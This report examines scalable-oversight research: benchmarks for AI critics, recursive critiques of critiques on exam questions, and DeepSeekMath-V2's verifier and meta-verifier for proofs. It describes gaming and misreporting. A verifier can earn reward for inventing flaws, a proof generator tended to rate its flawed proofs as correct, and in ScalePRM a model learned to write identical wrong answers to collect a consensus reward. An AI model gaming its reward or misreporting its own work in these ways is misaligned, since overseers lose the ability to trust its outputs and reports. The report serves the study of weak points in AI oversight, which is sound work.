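| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions, chosen so that 80% were wrong | Two clinicians for each question |
| CELS | Arguments by language models about American law, surgery, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language | At least two lawyers, clinicians or experienced Lojban speakers for each sentence |
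| Python650 | Programs, half with a planted bug, and arguments that each program is correct or incorrect | Two programmers for each program |

The ground truth is most reliable for the programs, because the researchers kept a planted bug only if the program then failed a test. Correct medical answers are much harder to establish. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet, but for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians reached the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and left them out of their results.

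The experts also often disagreed about which sentences were flawed. In the surgical arguments, at least one of the two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. The researchers treated the remaining 479 as ambiguous and didn't test models on them. Excluding these sentences makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the ones on which a rater would most need help.

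Python650 includes a test of judging critiques. The rater receives a program and an argument about whether it works, decides whether the argument reaches the right verdict and, if not, explains what is wrong with it. Programmers got the verdict right 92% of the time, but their explanation matched the recorded one only 60% of the time. The hardest arguments reached the right verdict for bad reasons, and on these the programmers' explanation matched only 26% of the time.

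In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025 matched the recorded explanation for 77% of arguments with the wrong verdict and 40% of those with the right verdict but bad reasons. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because an argument can be wrong in several ways, the record used for grading contained one expert's explanation, and a language model decided whether two explanations matched. The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict about a program.

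A record can also describe a planted change that does no harm. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning programs for models to repair, checks for this by measuring each change's separate effect on the program's results. Some of the changes are decoys with no effect. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, still has to judge, using the measurements, whether a repair removes the harmful changes. A repair that alters only decoys fails, even if the program's score recovers.

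### Code reviewers in everyday use

OpenAI went on to build a code reviewer that developers use in their daily work. It can read a whole project and run code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain why they accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

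value = *p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour and a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the time spent checking. A comment is then worth making when *p* is above about 21% if checking takes five minutes, or about 57% if it takes half an hour. A critic can therefore make more mistakes and still be useful when its complaints are easy to check.

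Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice when they use automated checks to train a model that writes code, preferring to catch as many errors as possible and tolerate false alarms. The best balance between catching real bugs and reporting nonexistent ones thus depends on how the critic is used.

In everyday use, developers rather than paid raters judge the reviewer's comments. They change their code after 53% of the comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments are positive. But a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one that isn't worth the trouble. OpenAI's team also tested the reviewer on problems that developers had already confirmed. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether any new problem the reviewer reports is real. The test with planted bugs had the same limitation.

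In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured both how useful a reviewer's comments were and whether they caught a known bug. They took documented bugs from open-source Python projects, traced each to the change that introduced it, and asked AI reviewers to review that change. The bugs occurred naturally, but someone eventually found and fixed each one, so the record is more reliable than a rater's opinion. Across 174 cases, the best reviewers caught about a third of the known bugs. The language models that served as judges considered 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, so someone who read only those comments could easily have thought it a good reviewer, but it caught only 8% of the bugs.

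The usefulness scores are also less certain than the detection scores, because they include every other suggestion that a judge considered valid. The three judges gave quite different scores to the same comments. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Pereira and colleagues also had four models criticise and revise their own reviews. This raised the share of known bugs caught and the share of useful comments for every model, though the gain in bugs caught wasn't always statistically significant. The revised reviews took more computation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the criticism itself.

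## Experiments with critiques of critiques on exam questions

In OpenAI's studies of summaries and code, people judged critiques, but nobody tested whether criticising the critiques would make judging them easier. Wen and colleagues tested this on exam questions, with chains of critiques up to the third order. They hypothesised that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that the same holds at every further level. If both hypotheses were true, people could handle the regress by adding levels until the judgement became easy enough for them.

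### Choosing between two answers, then between two critiques

Each chain begins with a multiple-choice question and two answers to it, both with written reasoning. It then continues as follows:

1. A first-order critic reads the question and both answers, explains which reasoning holds up, and chooses an answer to the question.
2. A second-order critic reads the question, both answers and two first-order critiques, and also chooses an answer.
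3. A third-order critic reads all of this and two second-order critiques, which makes six texts besides the question, and chooses an answer.

A "critique" in this experiment is therefore a comparison that ends in an answer. Participants could point out flaws, but unlike the labelers in the study by Saunders and colleagues, they never had to decide whether an alleged flaw existed and mattered.

The participants' guidelines illustrate good and poor second-order critiques with a question about an article on traditional crafts. The question asks which of four options doesn't reflect the value of passing such crafts on. The two answers given are A, the use of farm tools such as ploughs and hoes, and B, the making of medical pottery. B is correct because the article mentions household pottery but not medical pottery. Both first-order critics choose B. In a sample rated as good, a second-order critic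 agrees with B but objects to one critic's reason for rejecting A, because "handicraft marks" on a tool don't necessarily make it a traditional craft. In a sample rated as poor, the second-order critic writes only that both critics are right and that the answer is B.

Both samples would receive the same score, because the researchers compared the chosen answer at every level with the exam's answer key. The score doesn't depend on whether the second-order critic objected to the critic's reasoning, or on whether the objection was valid. A participant could ignore the critiques, solve the question herself and still score a point.

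The researchers could end the chain of critiques by checking the answer key, which the participants didn't have. Someone using the method on a question without a key would have to trust the last critic's answer. Unlike the sides in a debate, the critics also gain nothing by exposing each other's mistakes.

### Five exams and 32 participants

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They took 64 questions from each of five sources:

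- an English reading test for Chinese university students, which few of the participants had passed
- the mathematics part of the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, using only questions of moderate difficulty
- the Gaokao's Chinese reading questions
- the reasoning questions in China's civil service exam
- that exam's puzzles about sequences of figures

The researchers assigned the work at random, so that everyone worked at several levels. Participants had up to 20 minutes for each question at each level and could not look anything up.

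In mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% for single answers, 82.5% for first-order critics and 90.6% for second-order critics. Accuracy also rose at both steps in the other four exams. The researchers tried third-order critiques in two exams, and accuracy rose again, from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics and from 60.9% to 67.2% in English.

Higher-order critics usually finished faster, although they had more to read. Answering a Chinese reading question took almost 18 minutes on average, while a second-order critique took about 10. Mathematics was the exception, with second-order critics taking about a minute longer than people who answered the question. Participants' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5, generally rose with each level. Wen and colleagues take the higher accuracy, shorter times and greater confidence together as support for both hypotheses.

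### A vote that takes the same effort

A second-order critique is the fifth piece of work on a question, after two answers and two critiques. Perhaps any five attempts would have done as well. To test this, Wen and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same effort, counting each answer or critique as one unit:

- Five people answer the question, and the most common answer wins.
- Two people answer it, three critics compare their answers, and the critics' most common choice wins.
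- Two people answer it, two critics compare the answers, and one second-order critic decides.

Treating the units as equal is reasonable here. At the measured average times, the chain with a second-order critic takes 74 minutes of work on a mathematics question, and five answers take 73. In Chinese, the chain takes 74 minutes and five answers take 89.

| Exam | One answer | Vote of five answers | One critique | Vote of three critiques | One second-order critique |
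|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
| Average | 64.3% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 78.8% | 80.3% |

On average, a first-order critique by one critic who had read two answers was as accurate as a vote of five answers, and it took three units of effort instead of five. Reading other people's reasoning was therefore more efficient than counting their conclusions. This supports the familiar claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

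The case for second-order critiques is much weaker. They gained 4.0 percentage points over the vote of three critiques in mathematics, 0.2 in English and nothing in Chinese. The average gain across the five exams was 1.6 points.

With 64 questions, each question is worth 1.6 points, so even the gain in mathematics amounts to fewer than three questions. The usual formula gives a rough idea of the sampling error, where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions:

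standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is 3.6 points for the 90.6% in mathematics and 6.1 points for the 60.9% in English. Over all 320 questions, the average gain of 1.6 points equals five questions, and the standard error of the difference is at most about three points. It is probably smaller, because both methods faced the same questions and hard questions lower both scores. The second-order critics never did worse than the vote, which counts slightly in their favour, but the data are also compatible with no advantage.

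A third-order critique takes seven units of effort, so the fair comparison is with a vote of three second-order critiques, which takes the same effort. The third-order critics were ahead of the vote by 4.2 points in English (about three questions) and 2.6 points in mathematics (about two questions).

Wen and colleagues also compared each level with a vote that pools all the answers chosen at the levels below. Second-order critics beat this vote in mathematics, by 90.6% to 81.3%, which the researchers consider evidence that the critics add something new. But the vote is a weak baseline. When it pools only two answers, they either agree or tie, and a tie is broken at random, so on average the vote can't do better than a single answer. When it pools two answers and two critiques, it gives the answers as much weight as the critiques, which are more accurate.

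### More to read, or an easier judgement?

The equal-effort vote controls for the number of attempts but not for what the second-order critic reads. The five voters never see each other's work, whereas the critic reads four explanations before choosing. She may do better because one of those explanations contains a step she would have missed, even if judging critiques is no easier than judging answers.

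A control that the study didn't include could separate the two explanations. One person would read four independent answers, and another would read two answers and a critique of each. If both were equally accurate, the advantage would come from having four explanations. If the person with the critiques did better, the critiques would have added something that more answers could not.

Wen and colleagues suggest several reasons why higher levels might be easier. One is that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one by itself. This could explain why a first-order critic does better than someone who answers alone, but it doesn't explain any further gain, because first-order critics are already comparing two texts. The researchers also suggest that higher-level critics attend less to details and more to general principles of evaluation. In the crafts question, however, the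 answer depends on the detail that the pottery isn't medical.

The shorter times and greater confidence are also ambiguous. If both answers and both critiques say B, a second-order critic can agree quickly and confidently whether or not B is right. To measure difficulty, researchers would need cases where the two texts the critic compares reach different conclusions and one is right. Wen and colleagues report figures for such cases for language models but not for people.

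### People judging a model's critiques

The hypotheses matter most when the questions are too hard for the person judging the answers, so the same participants were given questions that most of them could not answer. These were the last two multiple-choice questions of Gaokao mathematics papers and reading questions from a test for students of English. Two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the answers and the lower critiques, and a person wrote only the last critique in each chain.

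In three of the four combinations of exam and model, people did worse with second-order critiques than with first-order ones. The table shows these three, with the accuracy of the model's texts that people were judging in brackets:

| Exam and model | Person alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
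| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |

The large improvement over people working alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because the models were better at the exams than the people were. In mathematics, someone who copied the larger model's answers without reading the reasoning would have been right 63.3% of the time. People who judged those answers were right 68.8% of the time, so their judgement accounted for about five of the 25 points they gained. In English with the larger model, they scored 67.2%, compared with 65.6% for copying, a difference of one question.

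Still, people who judged the model's answers or first-order critiques were consistently more accurate than the answers or critiques themselves, as oversight requires. This advantage shrank for second-order critiques. People who judged the smaller model's second-order critiques in English were slightly less accurate than the critiques, although their average confidence had risen a little.

The drops from one level to the next amount to one, three and two questions, so they are as uncertain as the gains of two and four questions when people judged other people's second-order critiques. The experiments with people therefore don't establish whether a third level helps. The evidence for it is weakest on questions that people can't answer themselves, which is where they would need it.

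The models in this experiment were also not trying to persuade anyone of a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples might get through a chain of critiques and that the method could create false confidence in oversight.

### When both critics are wrong

Wen and colleagues also had models judge their own critiques. Qwen2.5-14B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, answered questions from five public tests and then wrote critiques up to the third order. The researchers kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, but less than 70% of the time.

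The scores for Qwen2.5-14B show how little the higher levels added:

| Test | Answer | First-order critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.7% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 25.7% | 39.6% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 34.7% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 36.8% |
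| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 26.0% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 28.2% |

The only large gain came from the first critique of answers about common misconceptions. Accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 points from first-order to third-order critiques. Gemma's third-order critiques were less accurate than its first-order ones on the science, misconceptions and academic tests. The researchers conclude that current models struggle with recursive critique.

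The equal-effort vote is also a poor standard for these models, because the choice of questions makes it so inaccurate that a critic can beat it without being good at judging answers. On the yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right half the time, but Qwen's answers were right only 26% of the time because the researchers had selected questions that it tended to get wrong. Voting among several of its answers made the usual mistake even more likely to win, and accuracy fell to 20.4%.

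The researchers also sorted the results by whether the two texts that a critic compared had reached the right answer. The three figures in each cell are the accuracy of first-, second- and third-order critiques:

| What the critic compares | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| One right and one wrong | 55.5%, 55.7%, 52.3% | 42.3%, 46.5%, 51.1% |
| Both right | 98.4%, 97.1%, 98.9% | 64.3%, 89.8%, 92.8% |
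| Both wrong | 1.1%, 1.6%, 1.3% | 13.6%, 4.8%, 2.7% |

This is the study's most direct evidence on whether judgement gets easier at higher levels. If it did, critics at those levels should be better at choosing between a right and a wrong text. Qwen was only slightly better than chance at every level. Gemma improved, but only from below 50% to about 50%. The comparison is imperfect because questions that still divide the critics at the third order are probably harder than those that divided the original answers. This could hide some real improvement, but the figures don't show any.

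Qwen almost always accepted a conclusion that both texts shared. When both texts were wrong, it found the correct answer only about 1% of the time. Gemma was more independent at the first level and corrected 13.6% of the shared mistakes, but it also rejected more than a third of the answers that both texts had right.

An example with invented proportions shows why the overall gains were small. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of answers, both are right in 20, only one is right in 30 and both are wrong in 50. A randomly chosen answer is right 35% of the time. With Qwen's first-order rates, the critic gets 19.7 of the 20 right, 16.7 of the 30 and 0.6 of the 50, or about 37 in all. The gain comes almost entirely from the pairs that disagree. If Qwen could always identify the right answer in those pairs, it would reach about 50%, but it would still fail on nearly all of the 50 pairs where both answers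 are wrong.

Adding levels of critique doesn't solve this problem, because a model that has learned something false can write the wrong answer, approve it as a first-order critic and then approve that critique as a second-order critic. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, describes the same weakness in ordinary self-correction. Revision works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, especially in small models. If the mistake comes from missing knowledge, the model's own feedback can't supply that knowledge.

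People share mistakes too, though probably less often than copies of one model. If each participant had an independent 49.1% chance of answering any English question correctly, and wrong answers were spread evenly over the three other options, a vote of five answers would be right about 66% of the time. The actual vote was right 55.8% of the time, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on certain questions or certain wrong options. Voting helped far more in mathematics.

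### A weaker critic above a stronger model

A separate experiment gives Wen and colleagues better results for recursive critique by models. Here the model that writes the last critique differs in size from the one that writes the answers and lower critiques. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes on the same 282,000 examples, so that differences in ability would come mainly from size. The experiment then had four steps:

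1. A model answers mathematics problems and criticises its own work up to a chosen level.
2. Another model, the critic, writes the final critique and says which of two texts is better.
3. The researchers train a reward model on these verdicts.
4. The reward model picks one answer from several attempts at each of 512 test problems, and a program checks it.

The researchers divide the reward model's accuracy by the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. If 80% of the problems had a correct attempt and the reward model picked one for 60% of all problems, the score would be 60/80, or 75%. This separates the quality of the supervision from the ability of the model that wrote the answers.

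When a critic with seven billion parameters supervised larger models, higher-order critiques generally gave better results than lower-order ones. When the critic was stronger than the model it supervised, judging the answers directly worked better. The researchers suggest that a strong model's critiques of its own work can guide a weaker critic, while a weak model's critiques may mislead a stronger one.

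This supports recursive critique when the judge is weaker than the model, which is the case that matters for oversight. It also limits the second hypothesis, because another level of critique didn't always make the judgement more reliable, and the benefit depended on who had written the levels below.

The setup was favourable in that the larger models had learned only to imitate examples and had never received a reward for convincing the critic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how reliable their critiques would remain after training with that reward.

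The setup was harder than the exam experiment in another respect. The critic had to prefer one of two texts and could not propose another answer, even when both texts reached wrong answers.

### Evidence from other models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with people or tested second- and third-order critiques on the strongest models of 2026. Later work bears on two related questions, though: whether a model's first-order critiques add more than a vote, and whether it matters who writes them.

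*RefCritic* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter critic trained separately from the models it judges. The paper compares this critic with self-critique and majority voting on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The tested models included QwQ and Qwen2.5-72B, both larger than the critic. Self-critique was at best slightly more accurate than majority voting and sometimes less accurate. With 32 attempts per problem, the separate critic raised QwQ's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over majority voting and 1.1 over self-critique. The competition has only 30 problems, so 1.5 points is less than half a problem on average. The result is more credible because several models showed the same pattern, but the improvement from a separate critic was clearly not large.

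*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) gives a more favourable view of self-critique. It tested whether a model revises its answers better when it first writes an explicit critique. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the critique raised the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5 model from 55.6% to 58.0%. On AIME 2025, it raised the same model's score from zero to 6.7%, or two problems. A larger model trained for mathematics gained about two points on each of two other tests. The paper argues that the critique helps by giving the model useful feedback, not merely by letting it write more.

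The two results are compatible, because a critique can help a model revise an answer even when the model is poor at choosing between finished answers. A model revising an answer can correct a calculation error without recognising which of two conflicting arguments is sound. Wen and colleagues' critics, by contrast, succeeded only if they chose correctly or worked out the answer themselves.

The models that Wen and colleagues tested on their own critiques had no special training in second-order critique. The researchers think models see too few critiques in training to become good at finding critical errors, and they recommend training models for the task. The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 did this for mathematical proofs.

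## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model trained to check another model's criticisms

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) explains how the company trained it. Developers usually train models on mathematics by comparing the models' final answers with an answer key. But a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. A program can check proofs written in a formal language, but not proofs written in ordinary language.

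DeepSeek therefore trained a *verifier*, a model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds, and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or severe gap gets 0. The verifier is the critic here, and its descriptions of flaws are the critiques.

### The right score for the wrong reason

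The team collected 17,503 contest problems, used a model to write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. The verifier then learned by trial and error. For each analysis in the required format, it earned

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

The experts had recorded only a score, so the reward didn't depend on which flaws the verifier reported. A short proof with an error shows the problem:

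> Claim: every whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 12.
>
> Step 1. Suppose 4 and 6 both divide *n*.
>
> Step 2. Then 4 × 6 = 24 divides *n*.
>
> Step 3. Since 12 divides 24, it also divides *n*.

The claim is true, but step 2 is wrong, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The rest of the argument depends on this step, so an expert gives the proof 0. Suppose one analysis reports the error in step 2 and gives the proof 0. Another accepts step 2 but wrongly objects to step 3, claiming that a multiple of 24 need not be a multiple of 12. The second analysis also gives the proof 0, so both earn the full reward of 1.

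Someone who trusted the second analysis would rewrite a sound step and leave the faulty one in place. Training would also have rewarded the verifier for inventing a flaw.

### Scoring the reasons as well

Shao and colleagues fixed this by having the analyses themselves judged:

1. They trained a first verifier on the experts' proof scores.
2. Experts read the verifier's analyses and gave each one a quality score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
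3. The team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict these quality scores from the problem, the proof and the analysis.
4. They trained the verifier further, with the meta-verifier's score as part of its reward.

The meta-verifier gives an analysis 0 if none of the flaws it reports are real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the analysis gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes something inaccurately or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit the flaws. An analysis that reports no flaws passes this check even if the proof has obvious errors.

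The verifier's new reward is

reward = format × score reward × meta-verification score,

where format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. For the proof about 4 and 6, five correctly formatted analyses would earn the following:

| Analysis | Score reward | Meta-verification score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to step 2 and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objects to step 3 and gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
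| Objects to both steps and gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects to step 2 but gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no flaw and gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The analysis that finds no flaw gets the meta-verifier's approval, but the expert's score still reduces its reward to 0. The meta-verifier discourages only invented flaws, so without a reliable score for the proof, nothing in the reward would discourage missed ones.

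When the rewards are multiplied, a verifier that gives a completely wrong score earns nothing however good its reasons are, so it learns nothing about those reasons from that attempt. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection for models that check images. In its experiments, a combined reward hardly improved the models' verdicts, while training on verdicts and on the location of errors as separate tasks worked much better. The problem is most serious for a verifier that is often wrong, but DeepSeek's had already learned to score proofs before the team added the meta-verifier.

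### Rewarding a proof writer for admitting mistakes

The team next used the verifier to train a *generator*, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked the generator to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of its reward:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score reward × meta-verification score).

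The proof score comes from the verifier. The score reward now measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and the meta-verification score rates the generator's description of its flaws. The incentives are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Honest self-assessment | Claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Acknowledging a mistake always increases the generator's reward, but fixing it increases the reward much more. A correct proof receives at least 0.76 even if the generator wrongly rates it worthless.

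"Honest" here means in agreement with the verifier. If the verifier wrongly scores a sound proof 0, a generator that correctly defends the proof gets no reward, while one that accepts an invented flaw can get 0.24 if the meta-verifier accepts it too.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward to train a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, but they set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removed the reward for self-assessment. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system used separate model judgments to choose which proofs to keep, so it depended less on the generator's assessment of its own work.

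### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need longer to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of them support it.
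3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

Suppose that *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, so that an analysis needs three of five votes. Four proofs might then fare like this:

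| Proof | Analyses that report a flaw | Votes in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three give 0 | 5, 4 and 1 | Label 0 |
| B | Two give 0.5 | 2 and 1 | Label 1 |
| C | One gives 0.5 | 4 | Discard or ask experts |
| D | One gives 0, two give 0.5 | 1 for the 0; 5 and 4 for the others | Discard or ask experts |

The meta-verifier confirmed two analyses that gave Proof D a score of 0.5, but the proof doesn't get that label because another analysis gave it a lower score that the meta-verifier didn't confirm. The procedure discards some usable proofs to avoid doubtful labels.

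These votes again depend on errors being independent. Suppose the meta-verifier wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time. If its five assessments err independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the mistake has a common cause, such as a convention that the model doesn't know, all five may be wrong together, and the vote fails as often as a single assessment. Two analyses that object to the same harmless convention can then give a sound proof a label of 0.

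Missed flaws are worse. If each of the eight analyses has an independent 25% chance of noticing an error, all eight miss it about 10% of the time, and more analyses would reduce this. But if the model can't recognise that kind of error at all, no number of analyses will find it. The meta-verifier then has nothing to check, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to treat such proofs as correct.

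The checkers in DeepSeek's system probably share some causes of error, since the improved verifier also learned meta-verification and the final model writes proofs as well as checking them. Moshkov and colleagues show how much a different checker can help. They examined 300 proofs, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as the standard. One version of Nemotron unanimously approved eight proofs that the jury considered incorrect, and a differently trained version rejected six of them. Both versions approved the other two in all 16 judgments, and a third version approved them in eight more. One of these two proofs had only a minor formal gap, but a counterexample refuted the other.

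The jury also made mistakes. At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave two of the system's proofs only one point each, while the system's own verifier and the jury both rated them higher. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to a "shared blind spot" in verification by models.

Shared errors become more dangerous when a model trains against them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers, explains that a model can learn to exploit errors triggered by a feature of its answers, such as their format, but not random ones. In an extreme case, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the consensus of its own 16 solutions. This worked at first, but after 150 training steps the model learned to write identical wrong answers, which earned the maximum reward.

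### What experts confirmed

DeepSeek's results rest on very different kinds of checks:

| Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|
| The quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 | The meta-verifier |
| The final model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems | DeepSeek's own verifier, by majority vote |
| Repeated self-correction improved proofs of problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | DeepSeek's own verifier, by majority vote |
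| Automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment | Quality checks against experts, with no agreement rate reported |
| The system solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition | Mathematical experts |

The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 is hard to interpret because the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied the training reward. The verifier may have invented fewer flaws, or it may have learned which invented flaws the meta-verifier accepts. Experts could tell which happened by rating analyses from before and after the training. The measure also doesn't count flaws the verifier missed. The training changed the verifier's analyses without changing how accurately it scored proofs.

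Automatic labelling entirely replaced human annotation in the last two training rounds. The quality checks are important evidence that this was safe, but no figures are given for them, so readers can't tell how often the labels were wrong or whether they were less accurate for harder proofs.

The competition results are much stronger evidence that the system's best proofs were correct. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. The experts assessed the highest-scoring proofs, and every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Where the system failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These results reflect the generator, the verifier and the search together, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

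### Is it easier to review a flaw than to find one?

Shao and colleagues justify the automatic labelling by claiming that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. They base this on their experience with experts reviewing flaws the verifier had reported, and give no measurements of difficulty.

The instructions make the meta-verifier's task narrower, because it doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct. To reject the objection to step 3 in the example, it only has to know that 12 divides 24. But the task is easier partly because it doesn't include looking for errors that the verifier missed.

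Deciding whether a flaw matters may be the harder part of judging it. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge university-level proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as serious errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports the same weakness in research mathematics, where experts never write down much of what they take for granted.

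The judge needs a standard for how much a proof may leave out, just as it needs one for rounding average marks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a second model the full list of reported errors and an explicit description of how strict to be. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has general scoring rules and the experts' examples instead. If it learned the same excessive strictness as the verifier, it would confirm the same petty complaints.

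DeepSeek could have trained a third model to check the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier's reward depends only on its format and quality score, so it can invent reasons for a correct score, just as the first verifier could. Invented reasons do more harm when they come from the verifier, because the generator uses the flaws it reports to revise proofs. Training uses only the meta-verifier's score, so a third model would improve explanations that have no further use.

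The recursion therefore stops at the experts' quality scores. These scores determine whether the meta-verifier is right about the analyses the experts read, but the meta-verifier has to generalise from them to judge new analyses. The last two training rounds relied on this generalisation for newer and harder proofs. Experts would have to score some of the analyses of those proofs to find out whether the meta-verifier is still reliable on them.

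### Comparing reasons with expert annotations

Kong and colleagues made such comparisons possible on a larger scale with a test of 888 proofs written by models. For each proof, experts explained what was wrong, marked the first fatal error, and listed any minor errors before it.

One proof is meant to establish that, of all closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap as fatal and an earlier mistake in a sign convention as minor. A verifier that rejects the proof because of the sign mistake reaches the right verdict but misses the error that invalidates the argument.

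Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as a meta-verifier to grade a verifier's reasons. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it receives the experts' annotation and is instructed not to judge the proof independently. It also penalises missed errors. A correct verdict scores 1 if its reasons match fully, 0.75 if they match partly, and 0.5 even if they match poorly.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Score when reasons count |
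|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 |

Counting the models' reasons for rejecting a proof lowered scores on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 points across the 11 models and settings tested. GPT-5.5 earned about three quarters of the possible credit for the invalid proofs it rejected. Claude rejected far fewer but earned over 90% of the possible credit for those.

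The meta-verifier agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. When the same model had to judge proofs without the experts' annotations, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. So a weak judge of proofs can be a good judge of critiques if it has an expert's record to compare them with, as in OpenAI's study with planted bugs. Here too, a verifier can lose credit for finding a real flaw that the experts overlooked.

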